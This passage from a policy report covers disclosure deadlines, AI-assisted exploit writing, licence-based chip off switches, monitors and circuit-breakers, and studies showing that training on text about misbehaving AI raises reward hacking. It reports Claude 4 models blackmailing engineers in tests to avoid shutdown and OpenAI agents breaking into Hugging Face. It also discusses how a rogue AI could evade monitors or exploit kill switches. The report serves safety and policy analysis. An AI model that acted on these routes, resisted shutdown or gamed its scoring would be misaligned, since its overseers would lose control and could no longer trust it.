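The length of the deadline is still a matter of judgement. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, plus another 30 if a patch exists but few people have installed it. The Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers for flaws, allows 120 days.

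These deadlines are effective because a software company that misses one knows its customers will soon read about the flaw. The electricity companies that missed the deadlines set after the Aurora test faced no similar automatic consequence. However, customers suffer if a software company ignores the threat of publication. CERT/CC reduces this danger by sometimes giving early notice to critical infrastructure sites that it believes are at risk. This is a form of tiered access, like the one biologists used for their DNA screening data.

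### How companies and attackers respond to disclosure

Disclosure deadlines are worthwhile only if publicity makes companies release patches faster. In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (2004), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues set out to measure how disclosure affected both companies' patches and attackers' behaviour. A later paper on the companies, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), concluded that disclosure sped up patches.

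Shape of Code (2016), a blog that reanalyses software data, plotted how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 waited for a patch. Its simple comparison of public and private reports did not seem to support the popular belief that publicity makes companies patch faster. But such a comparison can mislead, because researchers don't choose at random which flaws to publish.

Suppose a company takes 30 days to fix a serious flaw and 120 days to fix a minor one, and publicity cuts either time by a third. If four-fifths of privately reported flaws are serious, the average private repair takes 48 days. If four-fifths of published flaws are minor, the average published repair takes 68 days, even though publicity shortened every repair. Arora and colleagues' conclusion can therefore be correct even if a chart appears to contradict it.

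Attackers respond to disclosure too. Bilge and Dumitras studied zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before its public disclosure, in *Before We Knew It* (2012). Both worked at the security company Symantec, which had records of programs that customers had downloaded on 11 million computers. They searched these records for the first appearance of each malicious file that Symantec had linked to a known flaw.

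The search found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, and 11 of these were not previously known to have been used that way. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Attackers used 15 of the flaws against fewer than 1,000 computers each.

Bilge and Dumitras found that the number of attacks rose by between 2 and 100,000 times after a flaw was disclosed. They also found far more varieties of malicious file, and thought the most likely reason was that other criminals had reused exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) already proven to work. Of the flaws that were first attacked only after disclosure, 42% were attacked within 30 days.

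The largest figures may overstate the rise in attacks, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure but antivirus detections afterwards. Attackers already had all 18 flaws before disclosure, so the study can't show how often disclosure gives them a flaw they would never have found. Damage also doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the number of attacks, because attacks on patched computers fail.

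Even so, the result is a reason to doubt calculations that assume disclosure leaves the number of attacks unchanged. If disclosure makes attacks 100 times as common and nothing else changes, 99% of targets need patches to bring the number of successful attacks back to its old level. If attacks double, patching half of the targets is enough.

### How long a flaw stays secret

Symantec's records could reveal a secret flaw only after it had become public, but Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, were able to study flaws that were still secret. A private group that develops exploits gave the two RAND researchers information on more than 200 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, and they checked which of the underlying flaws had become public.

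An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, although a quarter lasted less than about 18 months. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stockpile in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years. The type of flaw and the kind of software did not reliably predict how long a flaw would stay secret. The Intercept (2017) noted that companies were no quicker to fix severe flaws than minor ones.

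Ablon and Bogart saw arguments for and against a government keeping such flaws secret for its own hackers to use. If programs have many flaws, revealing one protects users only modestly, because attackers can find another. But if there is any chance that an enemy will find the same flaw, keeping it secret leaves the government's own citizens exposed.

A 5.7% chance of discovery in a year is low for a single secret flaw, but the chance that outsiders will find at least one rises with the number of flaws. For 50 flaws, each independently having a 5.7% chance, it is about 95%.

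*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that rediscovery was more common, with a rate of 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser and 21.9% for its Android phone software. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. Ablon and Bogart suggested that groups that build exploits privately may search for different flaws, with different techniques, from researchers who intend to report what they find. This may explain the gap between the two studies.

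Ablon and Bogart's figures also leave out discoveries that stay secret, because a foreign intelligence agency that finds a flaw has no reason to announce it. Clary (2017) points out in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that critics of government secrecy worry most about these discoveries. The true overlap between rival agencies' discoveries could be higher than RAND's rate, or lower if the agencies attack very different systems.

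### Why the findings do not conflict

The same flaw could stay secret for years, then be both repaired sooner and attacked more often because it was disclosed. For example, a skilled group finds a flaw and keeps it secret for six years. Nobody notices, because few others look in the same place and the group attacks only a handful of valuable targets. When someone publishes the flaw, the software's maker hurries to release a patch, and less skilled criminals start attacking computers whose owners have not installed it.

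Disclosure also changes who is at risk. Before disclosure, the skilled group's few chosen targets, such as a government ministry or a defence company, are at risk and cannot protect themselves. Afterwards almost anyone may be attacked, but anyone who installs the patch is safe. Disclosure therefore helps most when people patch quickly. Swire's model rates how much disclosure helps attackers and defenders, but it leaves out the delay before people patch, which may decide the outcome.

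If a hostile state already knew about a weakness in a power grid, publishing it would create the same delay, and less capable groups could attack before the owner finished the repairs.

### What happened when someone stole the secrets

In March 2017, Clary wrote about how the US government decides whether to report a software flaw or keep it secret. He concluded from RAND's figures that federal agencies "may be stockpiling just enough" flaws, but acknowledged that the figures did not cover theft and that someone had already stolen American hacking tools.

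In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools taken from the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency. Attackers reused them in May in WannaCry, which locked up computers around the world and demanded payment, and in June in NotPetya, which began in Ukraine and wrecked company networks in many countries. The agency may have judged correctly that outsiders were unlikely to rediscover the software flaws the tools exploited, but the theft of its files exposed those flaws anyway.

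A thief who copies a collection of software flaws may get all of them at once, whereas outsiders who rediscover flaws find them one at a time. A government that kept all its switching instructions, damage estimates and lists of critical equipment in one file would risk the same kind of loss. It would be safer to divide the plan among the organisations that need each part, and to decide beforehand which credentials to replace and which owners to warn if it leaks.

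The attacks also show the limits of disclosure. Microsoft had released a patch in March 2017, about two months before WannaCry, but many computers still did not have it. Reporting the flaw years earlier would have given their owners more time to install a patch, but some might still not have done so.

### Giving defenders an AI model first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and initially restricted it to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders a "head start". The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

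Anthropic expected other developers to catch up. In its announcement, quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*, it warned that similar capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. The restriction was therefore only meant to allow time for repairs. Unlike the DNA screening researchers, who had restricted the details of a particular weakness, Anthropic restricted a tool that could find thousands of new ones.

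Defenders made some use of that time. Anthropic reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version of the browser with an earlier Claude model. But finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. In its first technical account of the model, Anthropic said that more than 99% of the flaws it had found still had no patch, so it withheld the details.

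Not everyone accepted the safety argument. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared Anthropic's launch to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, which OpenAI also withheld while promoting its dangers. A company does gain publicity by saying its product is too powerful to release, but Mozilla's repairs are evidence that the model could do useful security work, whatever Anthropic's motives.

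A more serious objection is that selective access favours large firms. Amazon and Apple already had large security teams, and early access let them repair their products before smaller competitors could. A hospital that maintains its own software, or a volunteer whose code runs inside thousands of other programs, may need the help more. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Some of the credits also help smaller users, because the partners can use them to check open-source code that many others rely on.

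Giving the largest firms access first is practical because one repair by Apple or Amazon can protect millions of customers. But the AI company may have a commercial interest in pleasing big customers, so the choice should not be left entirely to it. The company could publish its criteria for access and reserve places for small organisations whose failure would endanger many people.

The head start may also be short. Rescorla (2026) estimates in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that the best Chinese models have historically been about six months to a year behind the best American ones. The leading Chinese models in his comparison are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and their developers cannot withdraw access from someone who misuses them. If that gap holds, restricting a model gives defenders months to prepare, which is enough for many software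 repairs but very little time to prepare a power grid.

### From a patch to an attack within hours

Attackers can learn from a patch that a flaw exists and find clues about how to exploit it. They can then attack computers that do not yet have the patch. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could turn published patches for Firefox and Windows into attacks. N-days are flaws that are public but still unpatched on some devices.

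Security Boulevard's *Anthropic’s Mythos Can Serve Up N-Day Exploits in Minutes or Hours* (2026) reports the Firefox results, and Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* reports the Windows results. A proof of concept shows that someone can trigger a flaw, and a working exploit uses the flaw to gain some control of the computer.

| Result for Mythos Preview | Firefox | Windows |
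|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a proof of concept | 14 | 18 |
| Time to the first proof of concept | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time to the last | About 3 hours | Within 6 hours |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |

The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* reports that the Windows test covered 21 flaws, 14 of which Microsoft had rated as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Companies often use such ratings to decide which patches can wait. If AI makes exploits cheap, ratings based on how much effort a human attacker would need may understate the risk.

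The model wrote its first working Firefox exploit less than an hour after receiving the patch. Mozilla issued the patch 18 days before releasing the version of Firefox that contained it, so an attacker with the same model could have had the exploit before ordinary users could install the fix.

Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) contrasts these times with the weeks that such work used to take. RAND's data also suggest that it took weeks, since the private group needed a median of 22 days to write an exploit after finding a usable flaw. The comparison is rough because the group started without a patch to guide it and may have wanted more reliable exploits.

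SecurityWeek notes that writing an exploit is only one step in a real attack, which also involves finding suitable targets. The results therefore do not show that an attacker could break into a company within an hour. Anthropic was also testing its own product. However, its publicly available models produced some working exploits too when the researchers turned off the models' safeguards, so withholding Mythos Preview did not remove the danger.

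A rogue AI that could write exploits this quickly might use them to spread to computers whose owners had not yet installed the patches. Installing patches promptly would make the AI easier to contain, and governments can encourage owners to do so without revealing anything about their plans.

### When secrecy and deadlines both buy less time

The low rates of rediscovery in RAND's data depended partly on how few people were looking for each flaw. Outsiders found only about 0.9% of the flaws within 90 days. If AI systems multiplied the number of independent searches by ten, and each search was as likely to succeed as before, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days would rise to about 8%. With a hundred times as many searches, it would be about 58%.

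These multiples are invented, and searches by copies of the same AI model would not be independent. But the multiples illustrate why a deadline that was safe in 2017 may not be safe now. While a company uses its 90 days to prepare a patch, other people's AI systems may be finding the same flaw. A government that keeps a flaw secret for its own use faces the same risk for as long as it does so.

Shortening the deadline would reduce the risk of rediscovery but give companies less time, just as AI is increasing the number of reports they receive. Rushed patches are also more likely to contain mistakes, which makes customers reluctant to install them. It would be better to save time elsewhere, for example by preparing and testing a patch in private and delivering it to users automatically on the day it becomes public. Rescorla thinks the present situation favours attackers and may continue to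 for some time, despite some progress in using AI to secure software.

The same reasoning applies to any part of a takeover response plan that an AI could work out for itself, such as a ranking of a country's most important substations. Planners should use whatever time secrecy gives them to make those substations easier to replace.

Even with these problems, software is unusually easy to repair and can often be fixed within days. Equipment that controls machinery changes more slowly. RAND found that minor updates arrived about every 20 days for mobile phones but every 178 days for industrial control systems. Physical repairs take even longer. To replace a cable, for example, someone has to pay for a new one, get permission to lay it and dig the trench.

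Chains of command can be slow to repair as well. If a drill reveals that two agencies each believe the other must order a shutdown, officials can rewrite the instructions in an afternoon, but legislators may have to change the law, and hundreds of people have to learn and practise the new procedure.

A 90-day disclosure deadline could therefore work for a fault in the software that disconnects a data centre, but for a badly placed substation it would usually make the weakness public years before the repair. A regulator could instead set a date for publishing how many owners had finished their repairs, which would put pressure on the rest without revealing which sites were still vulnerable.

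## Off switches for AI chips and services

An off switch is a mechanism built in advance to halt AI systems or the hardware they run on. Repair deadlines are meant for weaknesses that already exist, but defenders who build an off switch would be adding a new weakness. If the wrong person gained control of a switch meant to stop a rogue AI, they could use it to shut down a hospital's computers, and keeping the design secret would not remove that danger.

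### Chips that need a licence to run

In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a renewable licence. Its report *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, describes a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had a current licence key and approved, up-to-date software. The manufacturer or a regulator would periodically issue a new key.

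The issuer would stop an AI by refusing to renew the licences of the chips the AI was running on. An AI that controlled a data centre's network could block an ordinary command to stop, but blocking messages would not keep these chips running, because they would stop when no new licence arrived. The AI would have to get a valid licence or defeat the module before the old licence ran out.

CNAS mainly wanted to make smuggled chips useless and to help enforce future agreements on AI. Axios presented the idea in 2026 as a possible "ultimate kill switch", but it would have serious limits in that role. An AI that had moved to older or consumer machines would keep running. Unless the licence issuer knew which chips the AI was using, it would have to stop a great many chips and everything that depended on them. If officials know which building the AI is in and control it, they can cut the power.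 A licence would be more useful against a data centre abroad, or one whose staff could not or would not act.

A shorter licence would stop an AI sooner, but a failure at the issuer would also do harm sooner. With a 30-day licence, an AI could keep running for almost a month after the issuer cut it off. A 24-hour licence would stop it within a day, but if licences expired evenly through the day and chips renewed them only at the last moment, a six-hour failure at the issuer would stop a quarter of the chips. Renewing 12 hours early would prevent this, because every chip would have at least 12 hours left when the failure began, but the AI would also have at least 12 hours left when the issuer cut it off.

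Much of the technology for off switches already exists. Apple's phones use on-chip security to block unauthorised applications, and some commercial hardware already needs an operating licence. But manufacturers do not usually design these features to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make them strong enough. Engineers could also spread thousands of separate licence checks across each chip, so that disabling one component would not defeat the licence.

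The proposal largely follows Kerckhoffs's rule, because outsiders could examine the design as long as the issuer protected the keys it used to create licences. CNAS rejected secret monitoring and back doors, and suggested a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of existing chips. But an open design cannot prevent someone from doing harm with stolen keys. CNAS counts it as an advantage that governments could require the features now and leave them unused until needed, but an attacker could exploit them as soon as the chips were installed.

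### China's questions and Nvidia's answer

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with US limits on exports to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either function.

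Nvidia denied the accusation and published a statement the following month. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes Nvidia's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia argued that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. It distinguished such a switch from software that owners choose to use, like a service for finding or wiping a lost phone.

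Nvidia's argument is persuasive against a hidden switch with one master control, but less so against a licence that buyers know about and security researchers can test. In December 2024 CNAS had acknowledged that hardware security mechanisms could be desirable or undesirable. Its example of a desirable one was the security module in Apple's phones, which accepts only legitimate operating software and helps deter theft.

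A phone's owner usually wants a lock that makes a stolen phone useless, but a Chinese company doesn't want the American government to be able to stop its data centre, and publishing the design would not change its mind. It would have good reason to buy chips without a switch, even if they were slower. An off switch that drove customers away would cover fewer of the chips that a rogue AI might use. Both sides in the dispute also had commercial interests, since Nvidia wanted to keep selling its chips and China wanted its companies to buy Chinese ones.

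### What the Chip Security Act requires

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China. The bill focuses on tracking where chips are. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats location checks and chip licences as separate mechanisms, a distinction that matters when something goes wrong.

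Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular way of checking a chip's location. A trusted server in a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can also delay a reply. Under a tracking rule, somebody would then have to investigate the delay. If the same check controlled an off switch, a busy network could shut down a chip that was in a permitted location.

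In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed a detailed version of the bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way to verify whether someone had illegally diverted an exported AI chip. The department could accept on-site audits, regular statements from a reliable company that it still had all its chips, or location checks. The bill does not direct the department to require physical changes to chips for location checks, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States.

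| Mechanism | What it does | Effect of an error | Position in the June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | Inspectors count the chips | An unnecessary inquiry or a missed theft | Permitted |
| Location check | A server times the chip's reply | An unnecessary inquiry or a missed theft | Permitted |
| Geofence | The chip stops outside an approved area | A chip may stop in the right place | Not required |
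| Renewable licence | The chip stops without a current key | Chips stop if renewal fails | Not required |

A clause in the bill states that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, overstates this when it claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause limits what the bill itself tells the department to do, but it doesn't stop a company from building a switch, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers.

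Nvidia's fear of a compulsory kill switch had some basis. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes a version of the act that told officials to assess further mechanisms, including ones that could slow chips down or shut them off. The paper also warns that tracking could introduce new security flaws. The clause on kill switches largely answers Nvidia's concern. On security flaws, Huizenga would have officials examine whether later additions to the chips could create vulnerabilities.

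The bill was close to becoming law by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 42 to 0 in March, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, and the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cited unnamed people who said the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to keep the bill in the final defence package with minimal changes. Congress still had to pass that package.

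Nvidia had also come to accept a form of tracking, though not a remote off switch. It and other companies had previously argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But that week, Eastland reported, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its chips for US government audits.

The tracking rules would also produce sensitive information. Huizenga's bill would let the department record each exported chip's location and user. This could help officials find the computers behind a rogue AI abroad, but a thief who copied the record could use it to locate many of the world's AI data centres. The department would also have to estimate the cost of defeating the tracking mechanisms on a large scale. Its report to Congress would be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, so it could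 publish its general conclusion and keep the analysis of weaknesses secret.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, thinks the bill's rules are too weak. She is a blogger who says she has no legal experience, but her objection to the audits is sensible. The audits in the bill are "periodic", and a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence beforehand, so she wants some inspections to be random. The government could then announce that it carried out surprise inspections and keep only the dates secret.

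### When a broken switch means off

Gruetzemacher would go much further than tracking and require robots to have periodic authorisation from people, an arrangement that works like the chip licence. He wants hardware or firmware to enforce this so that a robot's other software cannot override it. He compares his circuit-breakers for AI systems to the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge and the systems that rapidly shut down nuclear reactors.

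One proposal is for a circuit-breaker to disconnect the AI system if the breaker is compromised. A rogue AI would then gain nothing by breaking it, but a saboteur could break it to cause an outage. If the system stayed on instead, the saboteur's attack would fail, but a rogue AI could break the circuit-breaker to avoid being disconnected.

The better default depends on what the system does. Let a be the yearly chance that an AI attacks the switch and that a default to off would stop it, and let H be the harm this would prevent. Let b be the yearly chance that sabotage or a fault triggers the switch, and D the damage from the outage. A default to off is worthwhile if

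a · H > b · D.

If a is one in 10,000 and b is one in ten, the harm prevented must be more than 1,000 times the damage from an outage. These numbers are invented, but they show why a single rule for every system would be a mistake. A default to off is easy to justify for a cluster of research computers, whose owner may lose a few days' work, but harder to justify for computers that run a city's water supply, because people may die in an outage.

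Switching a robot off is also not always safe. A warehouse robot can usually stop where it stands, but a driverless lorry on a motorway has to pull over first, and a surgical robot must let a surgeon take control. Robots that need authorisation to operate would therefore need a safe way to finish what they were doing when their authorisation ran out. Designers would have to keep that final stage short and limited, or an AI could use it to continue operating.

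Gruetzemacher recognises part of this problem. He thinks automatic circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure across a wide area because a false alarm would do so much harm. But he also suggests that protocols might have to default to such a shutdown if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. This would protect against an AI that had cut officials off from one another, but it would also let a saboteur cause a huge blackout by disrupting their communications. A severe storm might have the same effect. A government that adopted this rule should at least require independent evidence of a takeover as well as a loss of contact.

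If a rogue AI found the kill switch in a defensive AI program, such as the "digital vermin" that Vermeer considered, it would want to use the switch rather than disable it, because using it would remove the defence.

The same danger applies to the AI monitors that companies use to watch other AI systems. If an AI could switch off its monitor, it could keep running unobserved. A company can prevent this by pausing the AI whenever the monitor stops responding, but then anyone who can disable the monitor can interrupt the company's service.

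### Hackers in the wiretap systems

The best-known recent evidence that attackers seek out purpose-built access comes from telephone networks. US law requires telephone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024 hackers broke into several of these companies in an espionage campaign known as Salt Typhoon, which US officials attribute to China. The press reported that the hackers had reached systems the companies used for wiretap requests. That November the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed that the hackers had copied some information covered by court-ordered law enforcement requests.

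This access was valuable because a foreign government could use it to learn whom American investigators were watching. The companies had built the systems for a lawful purpose, and the law limited who could use them, but a capable intruder could still break in. A hostile state would want the keys to an off switch for AI chips at least as much, since it could use them to damage an opponent's economy.

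The comparison has limits. The hackers also took customers' call records and some private communications, so they would probably have attacked the companies even without the wiretap systems. Public accounts also do not establish that the hackers entered through those systems. Salt Typhoon is therefore better evidence that special access is worth stealing than that it makes a network easier to enter.

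Spies and saboteurs would also use their access differently. A spy wants to read wiretap records for as long as possible without being noticed. Everyone would notice if someone turned off thousands of chips, so a state that had stolen the keys might keep them for years and use them only in a war. A lack of misuse would then be poor evidence that the keys were safe, so the issuer would have to replace them regularly.

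### How engineers could limit the damage

Engineers can make an off switch harder to abuse by splitting control of it. For example, five organisations could each hold a key, and a chip would accept a new licence only if enough of them had signed it. Suppose that each organisation has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others, and that an intruder can either misuse the organisation's key or stop it from signing.

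| Signatures needed | Yearly chance that intruders could issue false licences | Yearly chance that intruders could block all licences |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 23% | Less than 0.0001% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All five | Less than 0.0001% | 23% |

Requiring all five signatures gives excellent protection against an AI trying to keep its chips running, but a saboteur could stop every chip by preventing one organisation from signing. Requiring three of the five is a good compromise. The calculation is too optimistic if the organisations use the same software, because one flaw might let an intruder into all of them. Choosing organisations in different countries could make the switch more acceptable to foreign buyers, but those organisations might disagree in a crisis.

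Requiring people to be physically present protects against remote intruders. Gruetzemacher wants people to be able to shut down large energy systems by hand in a way that no cyberattack alone could bypass. He also wants two people to authorise any restart in person, so that an AI could not restore its own power over the internet. This would slow recovery. If 25 teams had to visit 500 sites and each team could restart four a day, the work would take five days.

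If each data centre has its own switch and its own keys, an intruder who seizes one switch can stop only that data centre. But officials would then need to send many separate orders to contain an AI that had spread, and operators would have to practise receiving them. An intruder who seized a central system that can stop either one site or a whole region, like the secret procedure for mobile networks, could stop the whole region.

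Fast, tested recovery makes sabotage less rewarding, because an hour-long outage usually does far less damage than a week-long one. Gruetzemacher wants circuit-breakers that people can reset quickly after an accident. The computers would first come back in a restricted "safe mode" in which engineers could look for remaining problems.

However, an operator may not know at first whether an accident, a saboteur or a hostile AI caused the shutdown. Restarting everything quickly may release the AI again, but waiting may give a saboteur the long outage he wanted. She could reduce both risks by restoring hospitals, water and communications first while keeping AI systems off. This works only if those services can run without the disconnected computers, which she can test in a drill. Portugal's two black start plants both failed at first in 2025, so she should not assume that installed recovery equipment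 will work.

### What AI companies have said about automatic shutdown

OpenAI changed its response system after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It told Axios that it wanted "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Its existing 30-minute rule favours stopping when there is doubt, but people have to act on it. Automatic shutdown would save time against fast-moving agents, but anyone who could set off false alarms might then interrupt the company's work without deceiving its staff.

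The company also said that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is encouraging, because a day is long enough to investigate and stop an attack. But the company had already studied this incident, and the monitor may perform worse against an unfamiliar one. An outside evaluator could test the monitor on records of other incidents that its designers had not seen.

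Anthropic has concentrated more on whether its monitors can detect sabotage than on automatic shutdown, according to Axios. Its system can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert staff. A delay does little harm if the alarm is false, so the company can use it more readily than a full shutdown. But both measures depend on the monitor detecting the problem, and Anthropic's monitor often failed to do so in the company's own test.

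Salesforce's MuleSoft, which makes business software, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that blocks the credentials an agent needs to do its work. An operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, all the agents in a company's account. This is a practical example of local scope, since an operator can stop one faulty agent without stopping the rest. MuleSoft says a halt order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it", but this is a seller's claim about agents that depend on credentials MuleSoft controls. An AI that had copied itself to a computer outside the system might not need those credentials.

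OpenAI disclosed how long its staff have to respond, Anthropic gave a failure rate for its monitor, and MuleSoft described what an operator could stop. Axios does not report who at each company may restart a system after an emergency stop, or how long a restart took in tests. The companies could publish both without revealing what their monitors detect. Customers such as hospitals need this information to decide how long they must be able to work without AI, and regulators need it to judge whether defaulting to off is safe.

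## Takeover plans that AI systems can read

AI companies train their models on text from the internet, so a published plan for stopping a takeover may end up in a future system's training data. A system with web access can also look the plan up. Publication could therefore do harm even if no human attacker reads the plan. A rogue AI could learn from it what defenders intend to do. Training a model on text about AI systems that turn against people might also make it more likely to do the same, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

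These dangers need different precautions. A developer can try to correct a bad tendency with more training, but a rogue AI that has learned where a switch is will still know after people discover the leak.

### An experiment with documents about cheating

In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported a test of whether training an AI model on documents about bad behaviour encourages that behaviour. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* examines reward hacking, which means gaming a task's scoring without doing what the person wanted. The researchers had an AI model write two sets of fictional documents. In one set, Anthropic's model Claude games the scoring whenever it can, and in the other it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour without showing examples of it, so a model trained on them could not simply copy it.

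The team then trained several models further on one set or the other. The set about cheating contained roughly 112 million words (149.9 million tokens). Afterwards the models did tasks that encouraged cutting corners, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone with known faults. The largest model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the set about cheating, and fell to 3.5% after training on the set about good behaviour. Haiku, a separate model, showed a similar pattern. One model in the series did not cheat more after training on the set about cheating, and the team could not explain why.

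Companies normally give a model further training, known as post-training, to make it helpful and safe. In this experiment, realistic post-training removed most of the harm. Models no longer tampered with the code that graded their answers, or tampered with it at a rate indistinguishable from zero. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, although some may have been due to chance.

Another result suggests that post-training can hide a tendency without removing it. After one kind of post-training, all the models rarely reasoned about how to maximise their reward. But when the team then put them through an exercise that rewarded cheating, the models that had earlier read about cheating began to reason this way much more often than the others.

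Hu and colleagues called their work preliminary and saw no immediate danger with current models. They gave the models a huge number of documents on one subject in a single block at the end of the first stage of training, whereas a takeover plan would normally appear among billions of unrelated pages.

### Newer experiments disagree about how long the effect lasts

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to normal conditions by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), far fewer than the leading commercial systems. One model learned from ordinary web text and another from text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for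 the other.

The team then asked the models 4,174 questions, each a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered the situations in only some of these questions.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
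| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% is the most impressive result, because the model's training had not included those situations. The filtering result is harder to interpret because the filter removed neutral and favourable writing about AI as well as alarming writing. The experiment therefore cannot show that the alarming writing caused the difference.

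The third row is fairly reassuring for anyone who wants to publish a plan. Adding more than five billion tokens of text about badly behaved AI raised the rate by six percentage points in the situations the text covered and had no effect in the others. Perhaps the web already contains so much of this material that adding more makes little difference.

Differences between the models persisted after post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one whose training included text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra material about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because earlier exposure to bad behaviour made it easier to train away. According to an online summary of *Alignment Pretraining*,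 further training on harmless material moved models back towards their rates before post-training.

Tice and colleagues concluded that adding good examples works better than removing bad ones, but they still saw a use for filtering out some material, such as technical details of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. By the same logic, a developer should filter out switching instructions for a data centre but could keep a general discussion of why people might need to shut one down.

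Their tests were simple, and they did not try the reasoning-focused post-training that leading companies now use. In March 2026 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported experiments that included similar training. OpenAI trained copies of a model about the size of its o4-mini on some 340 million tokens of the same invented documents, then taught them mathematical reasoning and coding. On questions like those in the original study, the copies still differed in the expected direction, but by less. In more realistic tests the differences mostly disappeared. On one benchmark, the copy that had read about badly behaved AI even did better than the copy that had read about well-behaved AI.

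Two months later Anthropic published evidence that the text a model is trained on early can strongly affect its behavior. In tests with fictional scenarios, the company's Claude 4 models had sometimes tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced this largely to a gap in the company's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations. When a model acted on its own with software tools, it fell back on expectations about AI that it had most likely learned from science fiction. After the team trained a model on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants it to have, blackmail in the test fell from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind lasted through later training.

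The two companies' results are compatible. OpenAI used fictional scenarios about AI systems in general and deliberately left out safety training, while Anthropic mostly taught a model about its own intended character. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether such effects survive different kinds of post-training.

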